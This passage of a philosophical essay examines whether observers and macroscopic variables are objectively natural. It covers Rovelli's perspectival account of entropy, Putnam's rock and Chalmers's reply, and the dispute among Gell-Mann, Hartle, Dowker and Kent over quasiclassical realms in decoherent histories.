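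Rovelli conjectures that any sufficiently complex system contains some subsystem like the one coupled to the yellow balls, relative to which entropy increases in one direction of time. In *Where was past low-entropy?* (2019), he makes the stronger claim that, relative to some subsystems, the entropy at one end of the motion is "arbitrarily low". If so, the low entropy of the early universe could reflect our position within the universe.

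The model is exactly the example that a critic of natural abstractions needs. For one of the small balls, the only variable that exists is the mean position of an arbitrary list of balls, even though that looks like a silly variable.

### Albert, Wald and Hartle

Rovelli concedes that this shifts the problem to explaining why we belong to such an unusual subsystem. He answers that evolution, metabolism and memory all need steady entropy production, so creatures like us can exist only in subsystems that have it. He compares the question to asking why we live on the surface of a planet when most of the universe is empty space.

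That explains why observers would be in a special subsystem if there is one, but not what makes it special. Rovelli and Vidotto (2018), in *Pre-big-bang black-hole remnants and past low entropy*, acknowledge that the earlier work left this unclear and suggest a speculative answer. If dark matter consists of the remnants of black holes that formed before the big bang, less than one part in 10⁵² of the early universe's volume was outside them, where we are. But they haven't worked out how being outside would determine a coarse-graining, and they call the scenario incomplete.

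The philosopher David Albert objected that real interactions are much less arbitrary than the ones in the model, since nature has only a few fundamental forces. Rovelli replied that a few forces still allow innumerable channels of interaction. Light carries an almost unlimited number of variables. The human eye picks up three of them, through its three kinds of colour receptor, and a radio picks up a single band.

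This is right about the number of channels, but the model needs an unusual kind. A radio responds to any signal of the right frequency, wherever it comes from, whereas each small ball has to respond only to the balls on a list. Nothing in a real gas could do this, because nitrogen molecules in the same state affect their surroundings in the same way. A physical coupling can select molecules by their mass, speed or location, but not by their individual identity. The model avoids this problem by making the balls distinguishable and giving every small ball its own force law.

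The physicist Robert Wald asked whether the entropy in such a model would reach its maximum almost at once, on the timescale of molecular collisions, and then only fluctuate. Rovelli answered that reaching equilibrium can take far longer than a collision, and that in our universe it does. But the slow processes that we know of involve familiar variables. Rovelli's main example in 2019 was hydrogen, which would have a higher entropy as helium but usually can't fuse until gravity compresses it into a star. Nothing similar slows the mixing of the yellow balls. If they were molecules in a ten-centimetre box of still air, they would mix with the rest within a few minutes.

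James Hartle, also a physicist, pointed out that the variables we interact with are averages of conserved quantities, such as energy, over regions of space and time. He asked whether these are varied enough for Rovelli's mechanism. Rovelli said they are, because such averages carry a huge amount of information, "as our eyes testify". He added that space and time may emerge from something deeper in a quantum theory of gravity, perhaps in a similarly perspectival way. By appealing to our eyes, Rovelli concedes a lot to the defender of natural abstractions. If every subsystem is limited to the same set of regional averages, subsystems can differ in which averages they use, but none uses the parity of a digit.

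Rovelli's 2019 paper traces almost all the low entropy of the early universe to a single variable, the scale factor, which measures how far space has expanded and which started out far from its equilibrium value. In any large system, some variables will be far from equilibrium just by chance, and this one counts as low entropy only because we treat it as macroscopic. Rovelli leaves open whether the scale factor is objectively special or special only because of how we interact with the universe. It seems more likely to be objectively special, because the expansion of space stretches the light from every distant galaxy. A vast number of differently placed observers could therefore measure the scale factor, while nothing similar is true of a random list of particles.

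### How lucky could a subsystem be?

The model also includes, by assumption, one small ball for every subset of the large balls. A thousand large balls have 2¹⁰⁰⁰ subsets, or about 10³⁰¹, while the observable universe contains about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Even if every atom were a separate subsystem, they could cover all the subsets of only 265 balls. In a real gas, almost every subset would have nothing coupled to it.

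So suppose instead that the couplings are random. Let there be 10²³ balls and 10⁸⁰ subsystems, each coupled to the mean position of a randomly chosen half of the balls. That mean is typically about

0.577/√(5 × 10²²) ≈ 2.6 × 10⁻¹²

from the centre. Some subsystems will do better by luck. The chance of landing more than z standard deviations from the average falls roughly as e^(−z²/2), so the luckiest of M subsystems should be about √(2 ln M) standard deviations away. For M = 10⁸⁰ this is

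√(2 × 184) ≈ 19,

so the best-placed subsystem starts about 19 × 2.6 × 10⁻¹² ≈ 5 × 10⁻¹¹ from equilibrium. The subsets overlap, which makes the true figure slightly smaller. The yellow balls, by comparison, started at 0.5. In a ten-centimetre box, 5 × 10⁻¹¹ corresponds to about a fortieth of the width of an atom.

Using a different variable wouldn't help much. If a partition has K macrostates, at most a fraction K × e^(−d) of all microstates can be in macrostates whose entropy is d or more below the maximum. So if we choose M such partitions without regard to the actual microstate, we can expect the lowest entropy among them to be at most about ln M + ln K below the maximum. For 10⁸⁰ partitions of a million macrostates each, that is 184 + 14, or about 200 units.

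The biosphere, Rovelli's own example of a subsystem with a direction of time, needs far more than this. For each photon of sunlight it absorbs, the Earth radiates the energy away as around twenty lower-frequency infrared photons. This produces roughly 80 units of entropy, so even the most favourable random subsystem could produce less entropy in total than the Earth does from three photons of sunlight.

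Rovelli could reply that real couplings aren't random, because organisms evolve to exploit whatever they can. But evolution needs a supply of low entropy before it can start, so it can't create that supply. A coupling that fits the gas also requires a lot of information. Picking out the yellow balls from the other 500 takes about a thousand bits about where the balls were at noon. For 10²³ balls it takes about 10²³ bits. A subsystem whose structure contained all this information would be extraordinarily correlated with the gas. Since the subsystem is part of the universe, the universe as a whole would be in a very special state, which is what the conjecture was supposed to avoid.

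This seems to be a serious problem for Rovelli's conjecture as an explanation of the arrow of time. It also weakens the critic's case, because it shows that a partition can exist mathematically without anything in the world being coupled to it.

### Partitional languages

The estimate counts only subsystems made of ordinary matter, but Soto's version of the objection doesn't have that restriction. Soto counts any pattern that persists over time as an observer, including patterns built on partitions that look like noise to us. Soto says such a pattern will notice others written in the same "partitional language", a family of partitions that share a lot of information with one another, as living bodies and air pressure do.

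One of Soto's illustrations is a computer simulation of our universe whose code has been scrambled, for example by shuffling positions in space. Someone watching the simulation might never find a molecule, or even notice that objects mostly affect nearby objects. With the right rule for unscrambling it, they would see our universe. Soto also accepted homomorphic encryption as an example. This technique lets a computer add and multiply encrypted numbers without decrypting them, so an orderly calculation looks like gibberish to anyone without the key.

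Soto noticed the resemblance to dust theory, an idea from Greg Egan's 1994 novel *Permutation City*. According to dust theory, an observer's successive states can be arranged in any way in space and time. If some way of ordering and decoding scattered bits of matter yields a coherent series of experiences, somebody has those experiences.

Egan writes in *The Dust Theory* that he has yet to hear a convincing refutation of dust theory on purely logical grounds. Some readers insist that conscious states must cause one another, but the theory holds that causation is nothing more than correlation between states. Egan still doesn't take the theory very seriously, because our universe is "far too orderly". An observer needs only enough order to keep existing, so if every possible decoding were real, observers surrounded by chaos would outnumber those surrounded by uniform laws by billions to one.

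Stoica's *Are observers reducible to structures?* (2023) develops a similar argument into a theorem. The laws of physics describe relations between quantities, and we can rewrite them in other variables without changing their form. Suppose a woman remembers a table in the corner of her kitchen, and the table is there. Stoica argues that in some other set of variables, with exactly the same laws, the same state of the universe contains a structure identical to her but no table, and that with the right choice of variables the surroundings can look any way at all.

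If all these identical structures are observers, and no set of variables takes priority, then she can learn nothing about her surroundings from her memories. Given twenty independent yes-or-no memories, each as likely to be wrong as right, only about one structure in a million would have them all correct. Stoica shows that the argument also works in classical physics, so it doesn't depend on any puzzle about quantum measurement.

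Stoica concludes that there must be more to observers than their structure, and that only one set of variables can support them, apart from trivial differences such as a change of reference frame. But someone who thinks observers are only structure could instead deny that all sets of variables count equally. Stoica regards that as introducing preferred variables "by a sleight of hand", though a defender of natural abstractions would willingly do so openly.

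Either way, anyone who trusts their own memory has a good reason to reject the most permissive version of the objection, in which every decoding has its own observers. That reason doesn't explain why the legitimate variables are legitimate. It also doesn't answer a more moderate critic, who claims only that *some* alien languages have observers.

### Fifteen partitions

A commenter on Soto's exchange with Wentworth objected that people who learn our maps depend on our senses often jump to the conclusion that the territory permits any map. For example, somebody could define the centre of America as the point with half the population on either side, but hardly anything depends on where that point is. The commenter suggested that natural abstractions, such as pressure, are the parts of the world with unusually wide effects.

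Soto answered that "wide effects" has to mean effects on some other partitions, and that, as a matter of combinatorics, no partition affects more of them than any other.

To see what is right about this, suppose a world has only four microstates and cycles through them in the order 0, 1, 2, 3. There are 15 ways to partition the microstates into groups. One partition, written {0,1} | {2,3}, puts 0 and 1 in one group and 2 and 3 in the other. If the world is in {0,1} now, it will be in {1,2} after one step, and if it is in {2,3} now, it will be in {3,0}. So knowing which group of {0,1} | {2,3} the world is in now is enough to predict perfectly which group of {1,2} | {3,0} it will be in one step later.

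The same trick works for all 15 partitions, because we can always move every microstate in each group one step forward. It also works for a real gas in classical mechanics, where each microstate has exactly one successor and one predecessor. So if a partition counts as natural whenever it predicts *something* well, every partition is natural.

But {0,1} | {2,3} can't predict itself. A world in {0,1} might be in 0, in which case it will still be in {0,1} after the next step, or in 1, in which case it won't. The partition is not closed. Only three of the 15 are:

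- All four microstates in one group, which contains no information.
- Every microstate in a group of its own, which is a complete description.
- {0,2} | {1,3}, in which the world switches groups at every step.

Only {0,2} | {1,3} leaves out some detail but still distinguishes between some states. In a cycle of twelve microstates, just 6 of the 4,213,597 partitions are closed. The law of motion determines which ones are closed, regardless of anybody's interests.

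Closure restricts observers as well as the things they observe. If an observer is a pattern that persists, its later macrostate has to be fairly predictable from its present one. A supposed creature defined by whether a digit in a molecule's speed is odd or even would be "alive" or "dead" at random after each collision, and couldn't keep a record of anything. Soto's own description of observers therefore rules out most partitional languages.

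However, closure still allows some partitions as strange as any in this debate. The total energy of an isolated gas never changes, so neither does its fortieth decimal digit. The partition by whether this digit is even or odd is therefore perfectly closed. To exclude it, the defender has to appeal to the limited precision of observers. Closure also depends on the timescale. In the four-state world, an observer who looked only at every second step would find seven closed partitions, and one who looked only at every fourth step would find all 15 closed, because nothing would seem to change.

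Strict closure is also too demanding for most of science, where the present usually determines only the odds of what comes next. If we relax the definition to allow this, the position of a single molecule qualifies. In still air the molecule diffuses at a known rate, so its present position gives the odds of its later positions, and its earlier positions add very little. The parity of a digit in the molecule's speed qualifies only trivially, since the odds are 50:50 whatever the parity is now. So closure rules out parity as a basis for observers but doesn't favour pressure over the molecule's position.

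The critic can also propose partitions that change with time. Suppose an observer uses {0,1} | {2,3} at the first step, {1,2} | {3,0} at the second, and so on round the cycle. The world then always stays in the same group, so the current group is enough to predict the next one perfectly. All 15 partitions can move in this way. Requiring partitions to stay fixed doesn't rule these out, because whether a partition moves depends on how we label the microstates. If we label each microstate by where the world was at noon, the moving partition becomes a fixed one.

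A moving partition doesn't help an observer built in our ordinary variables. Its receptors would have to change at every moment to follow the gas, so the observer would already need to have predicted the gas. A critic might answer that an alien observer wouldn't need special receptors if its own body were also described in terms of the moving partition. But that description labels everything by where it was at noon, so nothing in it ever changes, including the observer's memory. This makes the moving partitions perfectly predictable, but it also means the observer can't learn anything. The critic needs a description in which things change in a way that matches the workings of a mind.

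### Putnam's rock

The philosopher Hilary Putnam tried to construct such a language in 1988 to challenge the view that having a mind means running the right program. He argued that every ordinary object, such as a rock, runs every program of a simple kind, so on this view a rock would have a mind.

Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, reconstructs Putnam's argument with a machine that alternates between two states, A and B, once a minute. Putnam considers a rock between 12:00 and 12:07. The rock is never in the same microstate twice, since light and gravity from its surroundings keep altering it slightly. So we can group the microstates from the first, third, fifth and seventh minutes as a, and the rest as b. The rock then goes through a, b, a, b, a, b, a, just as the machine goes through A, B, A, B, A, B, A. With different groups, it would match any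 other machine of this kind.

Chalmers says that people misread Putnam's argument when they object that its states change with time. Putnam uses the clock only to pick out microstates, and once he has picked them out, the groups of microstates are fixed. Chalmers also doesn't object that the groups are unnatural, because he doubts there is an objective distinction between natural and unnatural states that could support this objection.

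He objects that the groups fit only one history. For the rock to run the program, it would have to pass from a to b *however* it came to be in a. If slightly more sunlight had fallen on the rock at 12:01, it would probably have ended up outside both groups. Putnam has matched only a single run of the machine. The rock would also need to make the right transitions in situations that didn't occur, which in effect requires the partition to be closed.

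Chalmers then shows that this demand is easy to meet. Suppose the rock contains a clock, which reliably passes through a series of states whatever happens around it, and a dial, which stays at whatever setting it is given. We can group the clock's readings to match the successive states of any machine that takes no input, and use other dial settings for states that the machine doesn't reach on this run. The rock then reliably implements every such machine. Closure alone is therefore far too weak to identify an observer.

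Chalmers attributes the problem to the machines' simplicity. Without input, a machine just follows a fixed sequence, and nothing like that could be a mind. Allowing inputs makes the task harder, because the object must respond correctly even to inputs it might have received but didn't. But an object that keeps a record of everything it receives can get around this requirement. For example, if a device that answers "zero" to every number also has a dial and a record of its inputs, it counts as running a program that checks whether each number is prime and then answers "zero" regardless. Chalmers accepts this as a counterintuitive consequence of treating each state as a single, unstructured item.

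His solution requires states to have parts. In what he calls a combinatorial-state automaton, each state is a list of components, and each component's next value can depend on all the others. A physical system runs the program only if it has a separate part for each component and would respond correctly to every combination of their values. One can still fake this by having every part store the full history of all the others, but the fake system then grows exponentially. With three components, it triples in size at every step, so after 100 steps it is about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times its original size. A fake with as many parts as a brain would become larger than the universe in a fraction of a second.

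Chalmers's argument is a strong reply to the idea that observers can be found in any matter by decoding it cleverly enough. When a commenter suggested that the necessary decoding table might not fit in the universe, Soto replied that any limit on its complexity would be arbitrary. Chalmers's limit is not arbitrary, because it follows from what he requires the physical parts to do. A system contrived to meet those requirements would need more matter than the universe contains.

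Not everyone accepts that responses to merely possible inputs are relevant. *Counterfactuals cannot count* (Bishop 2002) defends a weaker version of Putnam's claim, which says that over a finite period every open system reproduces the trace of a program, meaning the states the program goes through on one particular run. If a trace were enough to make an observer, the critic could use the original rock.

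A trace isn't enough for observation, though whether it is enough for *consciousness* is a difficult question. A thermometer that would show 20 degrees whatever the weather isn't measuring the temperature, even on a day when its reading is correct. An observer's channels have to meet the same standard, so the embedded-observer reply has always relied on what would happen if the world were different.

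Chalmers agrees that the same lump of matter can support more than one mind, as a computer running two sufficiently advanced programs might. Whether a given description fits a physical system is objective, but several can fit at once. So the critic can still argue that more than one partition might have an observer, even if most have none.

He also requires each component of a program to occupy its own region of space, which matters more for this dispute. He shows that if the components could be any features of the whole system, requiring separate parts would achieve nothing, because any unstructured machine could be redescribed as one with parts. He admits that the spatial rule may be too strict, since ordinary computers often move data from one place in memory to another, and he leaves open how far it can be relaxed. But some rule about parts is essential, and his is stated in terms of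 ordinary space. An observer in Soto's shuffled universe would fail it, however well its parts worked together, because each part would be scattered across the same volume.

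## Could observers exist in a world described by entirely different variables?

Physicists who apply quantum mechanics to the whole universe have argued about a question like Soto's since 1989. Their version is harder to dismiss than a scrambled simulation, because the rival descriptions come from quantum theory itself. The theory gives probabilities for histories about stars, planets and people, and equally good probabilities for histories about variables unrelated to these. If an observer could exist in one of the stranger descriptions, we would presumably find each other's natural variables equally strange.

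### Histories and realms

The dispute takes place within decoherent histories (also called consistent histories), a version of quantum theory that Robert Griffiths introduced in 1984 and that Roland Omnès, Murray Gell-Mann and James Hartle developed. Textbook quantum mechanics gives probabilities for what an observer outside a system will find when they measure it. Nobody is outside the universe, so decoherent histories instead gives probabilities for sequences of events, whether or not anyone measures them.

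A history is a list of answers to questions about successive times, such as "Is the Earth's centre of mass in this region at noon?" and "Is it in that region at one o'clock?" Each answer corresponds to a projection P, an operation that keeps the part of the quantum state in which the answer is true and removes the rest. Applying the projections in order to the universe's state Ψ gives the history's branch,

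|Ψ_α⟩ = Pₙ … P₂ P₁ |Ψ⟩,

where each P allows for the passage of time up to its own question. The probability of the history is the squared length of its branch.

These numbers don't always behave like probabilities. Take an undisturbed system in the + state, and ask first whether it is in 0 or 1 and then whether it is in + or −. Each of the four possible histories gets a probability of 1/4, so the system seems to have a 50 per cent chance of ending in −. If we leave out the first question, the chance is zero, because the two routes to − cancel. To exclude such cases, Gell-Mann and Hartle require the branches of different histories to have almost no overlap:

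⟨Ψ_α|Ψ_β⟩ ≈ 0 whenever α and β differ.

The probability of a coarse-grained history then equals the sum of the probabilities of the more detailed histories it covers. A set of coarse-grained histories that meets this condition is called a realm. Some coarse-graining is unavoidable, because a set of histories that followed every particle exactly would not meet the condition.

The difficulty is that the same universe has many realms, which can't be combined into a single consistent description. *Incompatible Multiple Consistent Sets of Histories and Measures of Quantumness* (Halliwell, 2017) discusses a particle that can be in any of three boxes. It starts in the state (|1⟩ + |2⟩ + |3⟩)/√3, and an experimenter later finds it in the state (|1⟩ + |2⟩ − |3⟩)/√3. Between these two times, one realm distinguishes only "box 1" from "box 2 or 3". The contributions from boxes 2 and 3 cancel, so in this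 realm the particle was certainly in box 1. Another realm distinguishes only "box 2" from "box 1 or 3", and there the particle was certainly in box 2.

Griffiths avoids the contradiction by forbidding anyone to combine conclusions from incompatible realms, meaning realms that don't fit into a single more detailed one. According to *An Introduction to the Foundations and Interpretations of Quantum Mechanics* (2026), the drawback of this rule is that the theory allows many incompatible but equally valid accounts, so it doesn't select a unique account of the past.

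### The familiar realm

We nevertheless use one sort of realm almost all the time. Hartle (2016), in *Why Our Universe Is Comprehensible*, constructs it by dividing space into small volumes and listing the average energy, momentum and number of particles in each volume at a series of times. These are the variables in the equations for the flow of air and water, and enough of them describe a planet, a table or a cockroach. Hartle calls this a quasiclassical realm because its histories mostly follow classical physics, but quantum events occasionally disturb them.

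These averages behave predictably because the quantities are conserved. The energy in a volume can change only when energy crosses the boundary, so in a large enough volume it changes slowly. If the volumes are too small, random disturbances swamp the regularities. The right size also depends on what the volume contains. In their 1989 conference paper *Quantum Mechanics in the Light of Quantum Cosmology*, Gell-Mann and Hartle point out that smaller volumes may work in a history where the Earth formed than in one where the same place stayed empty. They therefore reject simply defining the classical world by a fixed list of variables.

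The theory doesn't single out this realm from the others, so in their 1989 paper Gell-Mann and Hartle explain our use of it by the evolution of observers, which they call "information gathering and utilizing systems" (IGUSes). According to them, IGUSes evolved to make predictions because doing so is adaptive. IGUSes focus on variables that decohere because only those have probabilities, and on quasiclassical ones because these are regular enough for a simple model to work.

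Gell-Mann and Hartle also write that it would be better to say an IGUS "evolves to exploit" a realm than to say it "chooses" one. Wentworth made almost the same point 35 years later when he told Soto that people don't get to pick which macrostates to track. In both cases, a physical process is supposed to replace the observer's choice.

Gell-Mann and Hartle, in *Equivalent Sets of Histories and Multiple Quasiclassical Realms*, gave a fuller definition in 1994. An IGUS has four features:

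1. It identifies and records regularities in a stream of incoming data.
2. It compresses them into a schema, meaning a model or theory, usually with several variants in competition.
3. It uses the schema, together with further data, to describe the world, predict what will happen and decide how to act.
4. The results of its actions affect which schemata survive.

Bacteria, people, immune systems and computers that evolve strategies for games all qualify as observers. The definition doesn't mention energy, momentum or even space, so in principle it could apply to a realm with entirely different variables.

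### Searching other realms for observers

Gell-Mann and Hartle show that transforming the starting state, the law of motion and all the histories in the same way gives the same realm in new notation. A realm is truly different only if no such transformation could turn its variables into averages of the familiar quantities over small volumes. If its histories also followed approximately deterministic laws, it would be a second quasiclassical realm. The cosmologist Alexei Starobinsky told Gell-Mann and Hartle that some science fiction writers call these "goblin worlds".

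Their proposal for investigating such realms is simple in principle. For each realm, they would sort the histories into those in which IGUSes evolve and those in which they don't, then add up the probabilities of the first group. The conjecture that observers need a world like ours would then mean that this total is high mainly for quasiclassical realms. Comparing the totals for realms with more and less deterministic laws would show how much regularity an observer needs.

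Nobody can carry out this calculation for the real universe. Even if someone could, quantum mechanics gives probabilities to the histories in a realm but not to realms themselves, so a total of 90 per cent in one realm and 1 per cent in another would not mean that an observer is 90 times more likely to find itself in the first. For the same reason, Gell-Mann and Hartle recommend saying that something "exists" or "happens" only within a single realm.

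Gell-Mann and Hartle's best example of an alien realm comes from the physicist Seth Lloyd, who described the universe as a quantum computer. On a smaller scale, a quantum system with four equally spaced energy levels never changes in a realm that describes only its energy. But the system also has four special superpositions of these levels, and each turns into the next after a fixed interval. In a realm that describes the system by these superpositions, it is a clock that counts 0, 1, 2, 3 and starts again. Lloyd similarly describes the states of the whole universe as the successive states of a computer. Gell-Mann and Hartle suppose that IGUSes running as programs on this computer would have a probability close to one, though they call the example somewhat artificial.

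It looks like a quantum version of Putnam's rock. Suppose a system cycles through eight states, moving to the next one at each tick, and we label the states with the eight strings of three binary digits. By choosing which state gets which label, we can make the tick perform any operation on three digits that runs through all eight strings before repeating. Most of the computation then comes from our choice of labels. Chalmers's rule about separate parts would probably exclude this, because the second digit of a label need not correspond to any particular part of the universe. But that rule refers to ordinary space, and the dispute is about whether an alien observer has to live there.

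### Could two kinds of observer meet?

If another realm contained observers, we might be able to detect them. Gell-Mann and Hartle suggest using a hybrid realm, which combines some questions about our instruments with some about the other observers. This works only if the combined histories decohere. Physicists already do something similar when they measure an electron's spin. The spin isn't a quasiclassical variable, but the apparatus links it to the position of a pointer, which is. Searching for these observers would resemble the search for extraterrestrial life, in which astronomers might look for a signal that encodes π or the periodic table.

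An earlier draft described the two kinds of observer as "communicating". Dowker and Kent, in *On the Consistent Histories Approach to Quantum Mechanics*, objected that this idea fails when there are three. If two observers communicate, the theory should give a joint probability for what both of them experience. But if observers in three different realms have a hybrid realm for each pair, nothing guarantees a joint probability for all three.

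Three yes-or-no questions show why. At least two of the answers must be the same, so at most two of the three pairs can disagree, and on average the pairs can disagree at most two thirds of the time. But quantum mechanics allows every pair to disagree 75 per cent of the time. Halliwell discusses a rotating spin for which this happens if the three questions are about times a third of a rotation apart. Each pair of questions forms a realm, but no set of probabilities for all three answers could reproduce the results for every pair.

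Gell-Mann and Hartle later wrote that the observers would "infer" features of each other, but Dowker and Kent reply that inference, like communication, needs joint probabilities. Dowker and Kent seem right that hybrid realms don't in general combine into one shared world. Their argument doesn't rule out contact between a single pair of observers, since two observers with one hybrid realm have the joint probability they need. But it shows that the theory would need a further rule about which observers can meet.

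### Why does the world stay classical?

Dowker and Kent's more basic objection applies even if nobody lives in any other realm. Suppose a set of histories follows a dust grain's position up to noon, and the surrounding light carries records of where the grain has been. We can continue these histories by asking either where the grain is at the next instant or which superposition of "left" and "right" it is in. Both continuations meet the decoherence condition as long as the earlier records remain intact. In the first, the grain keeps following a roughly classical path. In the second, the two answers are equally likely wherever the grain was before noon, and the histories no longer contain a path.

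Dowker and Kent argue that most possible continuations are like the second. They support this with counting arguments and exact calculations for very small systems, since nobody can list the realms of a realistic universe. If they are right, a classical description that works until noon gives us no reason to expect one afterwards, even though we confidently expect one and have always been right so far.

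They insist that this is an ordinary scientific question. For example, a theory might predict that a bubble of a different kind of vacuum will engulf the solar system after noon, with an average wait of one hour. The chance of surviving until midnight would be e⁻¹², or about one in 160,000, so anyone still alive at midnight would reject the theory. A theory that gives us no reason to expect the familiar world to continue is also incomplete.

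Evolution alone doesn't let us predict that an animal will go on experiencing a classical world, because an animal whose ancestors did well by tracking positions until noon fits both continuations equally well. The prediction also needs a rule that ties the animal's experience to the classical continuation. Dowker and Kent could find only one way to get such a rule from the evolutionary argument, which is to treat the IGUS as a fundamental concept and let it determine which histories matter.

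The definition then has to be exact, and they doubt that it can be. One problem is where the IGUS ends, which was already unclear for a person with a barometer. Another is that shifting the grid of small volumes sideways by half a volume gives slightly different variables that describe the same person equally well. Worse, two realms might describe an IGUS identically for half its life and then gradually diverge until they have nothing in common. Before the split, the IGUS could not tell which realm to use to predict its future.

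This vagueness matters because the exact boundary is supposed to determine which description of the universe applies. In biology it is harmless, since nothing depends on exactly where a cat ends. Dowker and Kent conclude that the argument has "simply shifted the difficulty" into the definition of an IGUS. The argument also threatens to isolate observers from one another. If each IGUS gets its own set of histories, two people could each believe they were talking to the other while experiencing different conversations.

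One could avoid this by making the quasiclassical realm fundamental instead of the individual IGUS. Everyone in the realm would then share a history, but they would have access only to quasiclassical variables, so they could hardly have evolved to use these over others. The persistence of the classical world would also become an assumption instead of something evolution explains.

Dowker and Kent see two ways forward. One is a theory of experience for deriving, from a description of an IGUS, the variables that describe its experience. This theory couldn't start from quasiclassical variables without assuming the answer. The other is a new law that selects one realm as the real one. Kent later proposed a partial rule, under which a vaguer history can never have a lower probability than a more specific history it includes. This excludes the contradiction about the three boxes, where "box 2"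 is certain in one realm and "box 2 or 3" is impossible in another. But Halliwell notes that Kent's rule still leaves many incompatible realms.

Some defenders of decoherent histories answer that the theory is meant only to give probabilities for whatever set of histories someone specifies, not to identify which realm is real. On this view, the continuation about superpositions leaves out where the dust grain is, but doesn't predict that the grain will vanish. This reply removes the apparent catastrophe, but it also weakens statements about the past. Dowker and Kent point out that "dinosaurs roamed the Earth" would then mean only that one acceptable set of histories contains dinosaurs, and the past would become "a vast library of consistent historical fables".

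### Can natural selection select a realm?

*On the Consistency of the Consistent Histories Approach to Quantum Mechanics* (Okon and Sudarsky, 2013) attacks the evolutionary explanation more directly. Natural selection needs a varied population, inheritance and an environment in which some organisms do better than others. But in the proposed explanation, the environment is part of what selection is supposed to pick out. Organisms that fail to find food die and leave no offspring, but this is a fact about a quasiclassical realm, so it can't explain why that realm came to be the relevant one. Okon and Sudarsky conclude that the argument is at best anthropic, meaning that we find ourselves in a quasiclassical realm because creatures like us couldn't exist in any other.

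This seems decisive against the idea that evolution chose among realms, but evolution could still have selected which variables organisms track within the quasiclassical realm. There, a population and an environment exist for selection to act on, so one can ask why birds' eyes respond to the positions of stars and not to superpositions of different positions. The 1994 paper includes a version of this question, about how likely it is that organisms "otherwise described in quasiclassical terms" would evolve to use very different variables directly. Ismael's argument about sensors and the model of the sea moss also belong here, because they explain which variables an organism tracks once there are organisms.

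Okon and Sudarsky also ask whether an IGUS can choose its realm. If it can't, the other realms seem to serve no purpose, and something else has to determine which realm the IGUS is in. If it can, the theory needs to explain how. The choice would determine which questions have answers throughout the universe and at all times, including times before any IGUS existed.

Hartle compared saying what is real "in a realm" to saying which events are simultaneous in a frame of reference. Okon and Sudarsky reject the comparison because all frames in relativity describe a single four-dimensional spacetime, from which one can work out what each observer will see. Decoherent histories offers only a collection of pictures and a rule against combining them.

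That is a little too harsh, since every realm comes from the same quantum state and the same law of motion. But they have found a real difference between realms and reference frames. You can calculate the time between two events in one frame from the time and distance between them in another, but knowing which history occurred in one realm generally doesn't tell you which one occurred in an incompatible realm, or even whether exactly one did. This is worse than the case of the two gases, where Alice could at least recover Bob's description from her own.

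### Hartle's change of mind

Hartle withdrew the evolutionary claim in 2016, in *Why Our Universe Is Comprehensible*. He asks there why human beings focus almost exclusively on quasiclassical variables, and answers that this isn't really a question, because it assumes that we are somehow outside the universe and could have picked a different realm to look at. In a footnote, he says he made a "related mistake" in early papers when he argued that we evolved to make use of quasiclassical regularities. Citing 1993 work by the philosopher Simon Saunders, he adds that there is no historical evidence for such selection.

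On the revised view, we are features of a quasiclassical realm. A person is a pattern in the averages of energy, momentum and particle number, so it is "a triviality" that people deal with the world in those terms. Observers never existed outside a realm, so they did not try out several and keep the best.

This is a good answer to why *human beings* use these variables. Hartle also takes the embedded-observer reply more seriously here than in the 1989 paper, because he no longer imagines an observer that exists before its variables do. But the answer would be just as trivial for any IGUSes in another realm. They would be patterns in that realm's variables and would deal with the world in those terms. Hartle's revision therefore agrees with Soto's suggestion that observers built on other partitions would find their own variables natural. It explains why observers match their realm without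 giving any reason to think ours is special.

Whether it is special now depends on whether other realms contain observers, and Hartle says that nobody can answer this yet because we lack a sufficiently general definition of an IGUS. Dowker and Kent had identified this difficulty two decades earlier. Hartle's 2016 definition no longer requires competition between schemata, so even a thermostat qualifies, but it is in one way less general than the 1994 definition because it describes IGUSes as approximately *localized* subsystems. A goblin whose parts were scattered across the universe would not qualify, even if it could think.

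The revision also does not solve the problem of persistence, because up to noon a person is a feature of both continuations. One could add that a person is by definition something that continues in quasiclassical terms, but this again assumes by definition what the theory was supposed to show.

Most realms are unsuitable for an observer, however, which narrows the remaining question. The 1989 paper describes realms built by repeating one question at every moment, reworded each time using the equations of motion so that it looks new. These decohere perfectly, and each answer predicts the next with certainty, but nothing ever happens in them. The moving partitions of the four-state world had the same defect. Hartle argues that IGUSes need regularities to exploit, randomness for evolution to work with, and enough complexity to make a model of the world useful. He points out that the early universe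 was very regular but so featureless that an IGUS would have gained nothing by predicting it. Lloyd's computer has no chance events after the first tick, so any randomness would have to come from its starting state.

Hartle didn't entirely abandon the older idea. In *Quantum Buzzwords* (Hartle, 2020), he writes that we "plausibly" evolved to exploit the regularities of the quasiclassical realm, and repeats that we are part of that realm. The two statements are compatible if the first is about evolution within the realm. He also calls it a fascinating question whether other realms have produced other IGUSes and we could communicate with them.

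### Is there only one classical world?

A proof that the quasiclassical realm is unique would settle much of this dispute. In 1989 Gell-Mann and Hartle wrote that it would be a "striking and deeply important fact" if one group of roughly equivalent realms were far more classical than all the others. The classical world would then follow from the universe's starting state and its law of motion, and observers could play no part in selecting it. But by 1994 they thought the universe might have several distinct quasiclassical realms.

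There still seems to be no such proof. *Time and causality in quantum gravity* (2026) says that there are in general infinitely many incompatible sets of histories, and that the theory doesn't single out any of them. *Does the Actuality of Life Favor Many Actual Histories?* (2026) addresses the same question of why the branches with planets and organisms should count as the relevant ones, and answers, following Zurek, that these are the dynamically stable ones. Stability is a reason to prefer them to arbitrary superpositions, but this doesn't prove that nothing else is stable, and Zurek's account starts from a division of the world into systems.

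The need for records might limit which realms could contain observers, because an observer needs a memory and some realms may not leave distinguishable traces of their histories. *Approximate Decoherence, Recoherence and Records in Isolated Quantum Systems* (2026) finds that there can be many more approximately decoherent histories than records to distinguish them. The geometry of quantum states makes this less surprising. A system with room for 10,000 perfectly distinguishable records also has at least 10²¹ states of which any two overlap by less than 0.1. The best measurement for telling two of these states apart would err only about once in 400 attempts, but no measurement could reliably identify which of the 10²¹ states the system was in.

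So requiring reliable records is stricter than requiring approximate decoherence alone. Redundant records are the kind that let many people see the same tree. *Redundant Records of the Past* (2026) constructs an example in which the usual signs of redundancy appear and the probabilities add up approximately as they should, yet individual histories still interfere. According to the paper, the different standards should agree in many practical cases. None of these results shows that only the familiar variables could leave good records.

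The other approach is to measure how classical each realm is and see whether one is clearly the most classical. Hartle describes a measure that adds a realm's entropy to the length of the shortest description of its coarse-graining, so a realm does well if it is both predictable and simple. But the length of a description depends on the variables used to write it, as it did for the microphone's readings of air pressure. Gell-Mann and Hartle acknowledged in 1994 that such measures of simplicity are not intrinsic to quantum mechanics.

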